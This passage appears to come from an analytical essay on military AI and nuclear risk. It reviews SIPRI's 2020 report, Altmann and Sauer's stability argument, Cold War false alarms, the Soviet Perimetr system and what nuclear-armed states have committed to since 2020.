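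Chang also doubted that traditional arms control could work for technologies that have so many civilian uses and that militaries already have in aircraft, ships and missiles. Chen was more open to a treaty. He said China would support a short binding protocol like the CCW's ban on blinding lasers if states first agreed on a definition. He mentioned arms races and a lower threshold for war, two of the concerns on Peldán Carlsson's slides, but attributed them to "some parties". He described weapons "completely out of human control" as something no state wanted to develop. A protocol confined to those weapons would not cover most of what worried Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin, including better sensors, more accurate conventional missiles and early-warning software.

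Altmann and Sauer use the same two-part idea of stability, but the danger they describe develops faster. In their 2017 article, machines react to each other before people can step in, whereas in the Rio paper people become afraid and change their policies. In their example, two swarms of drones face each other in a crisis, one mistakes a glint of sunlight for a rocket flame, and both open fire. They compare this with a biology textbook whose price on Amazon rose to $23.7 million in 2011 because two sellers' pricing programs kept responding to each other. Stock exchanges have circuit breakers to stop runaway trading, but no authority could halt two hostile swarms. The Rio paper does not discuss this mechanism, and the slides touch on it only in the phrases about speed and decision time.

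The remedies differ too. Altmann and Sauer want a binding ban on weapons that take life-and-death decisions out of human hands. They reject voluntary codes and best practices, which they say would do nothing for strategic stability. That is a serious objection to the Rio paper, whose suggestions rely mostly on states choosing to be open. (Peldán Carlsson's last slide does call it "key to agree on regulations", without saying which ones or whether they should be binding.)

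A ban would deal with the swarms better than exchanging information would, but it would not help much at the strait. Altmann and Sauer note that an unarmed drone that tracks a submarine for other weapons is as destabilising as an armed one, and a ban on autonomous attack would leave it legal. They propose verifying the ban with tamper-proof records inside each weapon, which a state would hand over if others suspected a violation. Investigators could use those records after an attack, but the records would not reassure a government trying to judge during a crisis what its rival's drones can do.

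## The 2020 SIPRI report on AI and nuclear risk

Four months after the Rio talk, SIPRI published *Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk*, a 144-page study of the same problem by Boulanin and colleagues. It starts from the hypothesis that military AI will affect nuclear risk differently from region to region, depending on the size of the arsenals, the tensions between rivals and how fast each side adopts new technology.

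SIPRI had organised the project by region too. At its four workshops, in Stockholm, Beijing, Sri Lanka and New York, AI experts met specialists in arms control and nuclear strategy. Three volumes of essays accompanied the workshops. Boulanin edited the one on the Euro-Atlantic area, Lora Saalman the one on East Asia and Petr Topychkanov the one on South Asia. The Carnegie Corporation of New York funded the work.

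The preface and acknowledgements don't describe Peldán Carlsson's part in the report, but the footnotes give some clues about her co-authors' parts. Two technical sections draw largely on chapters that Boulanin published in 2019, and the analysis of China relies on a review, probably by Saalman, of 400 Chinese-language texts.

One passage does match an interest listed on Peldán Carlsson's staff page. The chapter on national plans opens by warning that talk of an "AI arms race" can turn AI into a matter of national security and so help bring the race about, an idea the chapter links to securitization theory. This is weak evidence that she wrote the passage, because the theory is standard in the field and Boulanin, whose dissertation was on the security business, could just as easily have added it.

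### False alarms and the Dead Hand

The United States and the Soviet Union saw a role for automation in their nuclear forces as early as the 1960s, long before machine learning was very useful. Both were prepared to retaliate on warning, before the enemy's missiles had landed, and automated detection gave their leaders more time to decide. But the sensors and computers were unreliable, so people had to check their output.

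On 9 November 1979, computers at three American command posts showed a massive Soviet attack. Missile crews received a preliminary warning and interceptor aircraft went on alert. Officers checked the raw data from satellites and radars and found no sign of an attack. A software simulation had somehow got into the live display. On 3 June 1980, the American system showed another attack, this time with a missile count that kept changing. The raw data again showed no attack, and investigators traced the fault to a single computer chip.

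At about half past midnight on 26 September 1983, the Soviet early-warning system Oko showed five incoming American missiles. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov and his team could not establish whether the warning was real. Petrov reported it as a false alarm anyway, because he knew the system's limits and thought nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles.

Boulanin and colleagues use these cases to show why people had to stay involved, but the cases also show what those people needed. The American officers had data that the fault had not affected, and Petrov knew how the system could fail and what a real attack should look like. A machine-learning system that merged all the sensor data into a single assessment could remove both advantages, because its users might see only the result and even its designers might not know how it could fail.

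The Soviet Union did automate part of its nuclear command. In 1985 it deployed Perimetr, which Western writers call the Dead Hand, to guarantee retaliation if an American strike killed the leadership. The system checked three conditions:

1. Someone had switched it on.
2. A nuclear weapon had hit Soviet soil.
3. The communications link to the General Staff's war room was dead.

Perimetr would do nothing if the link still worked, but if all three conditions held, it would pass launch authority to whoever was on duty in a protected bunker.

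A person therefore still had to take the last step. The system may even have made a hasty launch less likely, because a leader who knew that retaliation was certain had less reason to fire on a doubtful warning. The third condition was the weak point, because Perimetr treated silence as a sign that the leaders were dead, and a technical failure can also cause silence. The United States feared a malfunction and built no equivalent, although it had rockets that could broadcast pre-recorded launch orders.

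### What AI could change

Boulanin and colleagues see major promise for AI in early warning and intelligence. A drone could recognise an unusual movement of troops by itself, and software could search huge collections of intelligence for signs that an enemy was preparing a nuclear attack. But no country has records of a rival preparing for all-out nuclear war with which to train such software. Boulanin and colleagues explain elsewhere that machine learning is only as good as its training data, but they do not raise this problem when they discuss the software.

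The report predicts much less change in nuclear command and control, because it was already heavily automated, simple rules would be enough to automate it further, and machine learning was too opaque to trust with it. Nuclear forces are also slow to adopt new technology, and the American military used eight-inch floppy disks to coordinate its own until 2019. Most experts opposed any use of machine learning in nuclear command, but in August 2019 two American specialists, Lowther and McGiffin, called for a fully automated system. The report suggests more modest uses, such as protection against hackers and long-endurance drones that could relay orders if satellites failed.

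Autonomy adds less to the delivery of nuclear weapons than it seems to, since a ballistic missile already guides itself after launch. The authors attribute the value of drones mostly to the vehicles themselves, which can stay out longer and travel farther than crewed ones. Commanders can also recall them, which leaves more time to decide in a crisis. Recall may not be possible for Poseidon, the nuclear-powered underwater drone that Russia is developing, which has a reported range of 10,000 kilometres. The authors note that nobody can operate a long-range vehicle remotely in deep water, and an order to turn back would face the same difficulty.

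Using machine learning to improve defences could either reduce or increase nuclear risk. Air defence systems have recognised targets automatically since the 1970s, but engineers had to supply examples of each target in every kind of weather. Machine learning could distinguish an airliner from a bomber with much less of this work. It could also find unknown malware in a country's nuclear command network, or the flaws that let an attacker in. The report warns of forged videos ordering a launch, and of enemies corrupting the data used to train an early-warning system.

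### Eight countries and thin evidence

The country studies cover the eight states that openly have nuclear weapons, but not Israel, which neither confirms nor denies having them. All eight had shown an interest in AI, but official sources contained little information about its role in their nuclear forces.

| State | Military AI | Evidence on nuclear forces |
|---|---|---|
| United States | The most open about its research; a $2 billion programme announced in 2018 | The 2018 nuclear policy review mentions autonomy only in connection with Poseidon |
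| Russia | A ten-point research plan in 2018, but no published military strategy | New weapons with some autonomy; reports of an upgrade to Perimetr |
| United Kingdom | A 2018 paper on combining people and machines | No official statement; American decisions likely to influence British ones |
| France | €100 million a year for 2019–25 | No explicit link in official documents; the authors expect caution |
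| China | A 2017 national plan joining civilian and military research | No official source; technical writing shows concern about missing an incoming attack |
| India | A defence task force whose full report is secret | The task force's remit included nuclear warfare |
| Pakistan | State spending on AI of about $3.3 million in 2018 | A "fully automated" command system, with no detail on what automation does in it |
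| North Korea | General statements by Kim Jong Un about science and technology | Speculation only |

*Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* warns that governments may exaggerate or hide their progress in military AI. In 2018, for example, a Russian general said of an upgraded bomber, "This plane has artificial intelligence." The authors could not tell whether it did, or what the AI was for.

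They are less careful in their own tables, which list uses of AI in each country's "nuclear deterrence architecture". Britain's nuclear weapons are all on submarines, yet the British table includes Brimstone, a conventional missile launched from aircraft. It also lists a commercial cybersecurity product as deployed, with a note that the armed forces may not be using it. The Russian table lists Perimetr as a use of AI, although the text says it is impossible to know how far its upgrades involve AI. The French entry on cyberwarfare repeats the description of an American competition, apparently by mistake. The tables usefully list technologies that might matter to nuclear forces, but they are poor evidence that those forces use AI.

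### How large a danger

Boulanin and colleagues think it is too early to know AI's overall effect on strategic stability, and they call their assessment "informed speculation". The effect depends partly on whether AI helps the stronger or the weaker of two rivals, because AI could restore mutual vulnerability only by helping the weaker one.

South Asia shows how difficult this is to judge. In 2019 India's army chief said India had to keep up with China's spending on AI, while some Pakistani experts feared that AI would help Indian satellites find Pakistan's nuclear weapons. An improvement India made to keep up with China could therefore frighten Pakistan. Pakistan might respond with cruise missiles that fly low enough to get past Indian defences, which could restore the balance or lead India to build more.

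The authors are more confident that AI will affect nuclear weapons in some way, which they call "beyond dispute" from a technical perspective. This is still a forecast based on what the technology could do, since the country studies found so little about what governments had decided. The authors expect adoption to be "slow and steady" and doubt that AI alone would set off a nuclear war, as Peldán Carlsson also did in her slides in Rio.

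The headline of SIPRI's press release, *Recent advances in artificial intelligence contribute to nuclear risk*, makes a stronger claim than the report supports. The text is more balanced. It reports the authors' view that rushing AI into nuclear forces would be imprudent, and quotes Topychkanov's warning not to "overestimate the danger" but also not to "underestimate the risk of doing nothing". The warning is Topychkanov's own, but it is consistent with the report.

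The authors propose four measures:

- Governments, industry and civil society should learn what the risks realistically are.
- Nuclear-armed states should be more open with each other about military AI, to reduce misunderstandings.
- They should work together on AI safety problems and on using AI for arms control.
- They should agree on specific limits to AI in nuclear forces.

The report acknowledges that the political climate was bad for this. The United States had left the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in August 2019, and it had not begun talks with Russia on deeper cuts.

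### Commitments and technology since 2020

The proposal for limits has had the clearest response. Just over half of the nuclear-armed states have promised to keep humans in control of decisions on nuclear use. SIPRI's 2025 paper cites the declarations by China and the three Western powers, as well as the *Blueprint for Action* from a September 2024 summit on responsible military AI. It cites no Russian statement, although Russia inherited Perimetr.

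If these promises cover only the final decision, they are narrower than the limits envisaged in the 2020 report. People already made that decision in 1979, 1980 and 1983, and the danger came from false alarms in the warning systems. A country could arguably keep a system like Perimetr and honour the promise, because an officer in the bunker would still launch the missiles. A stronger commitment would also cover early warning, for instance by guaranteeing that officers can always check an alarm against data that no AI has processed.

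Progress on the other proposals is harder to see. In 2025 SIPRI was still calling for research on how existing or new measures could reduce the risk. It also left open whether AI creates new dangers, worsens old ones or changes the way a war becomes nuclear. It had shifted its focus to AI outside nuclear weapon systems, especially software that advises commanders during a conventional war. Such software could push both sides to act faster, and neighbours like India and Pakistan already have little time to decide because missiles can travel between them so quickly.

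Some of the report's technical assumptions are out of date. Boulanin and colleagues considered only "narrow" AI, which works reliably only on the tasks its designers intended, and expected anything more general to remain science fiction for the foreseeable future. A single model can now write software, interpret images and carry out long tasks in many fields. Forging a video now takes little expertise, which makes the report's warning about fake launch orders more pressing.

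The concern about opaque and brittle systems has lasted better. SIPRI still listed both faults in 2025, along with hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and the loss of skill among operators who rely on machines. Petrov could overrule the computer because he understood the system well enough to doubt it, but an officer who has spent years accepting an AI's assessments may lack the skill to do the same.
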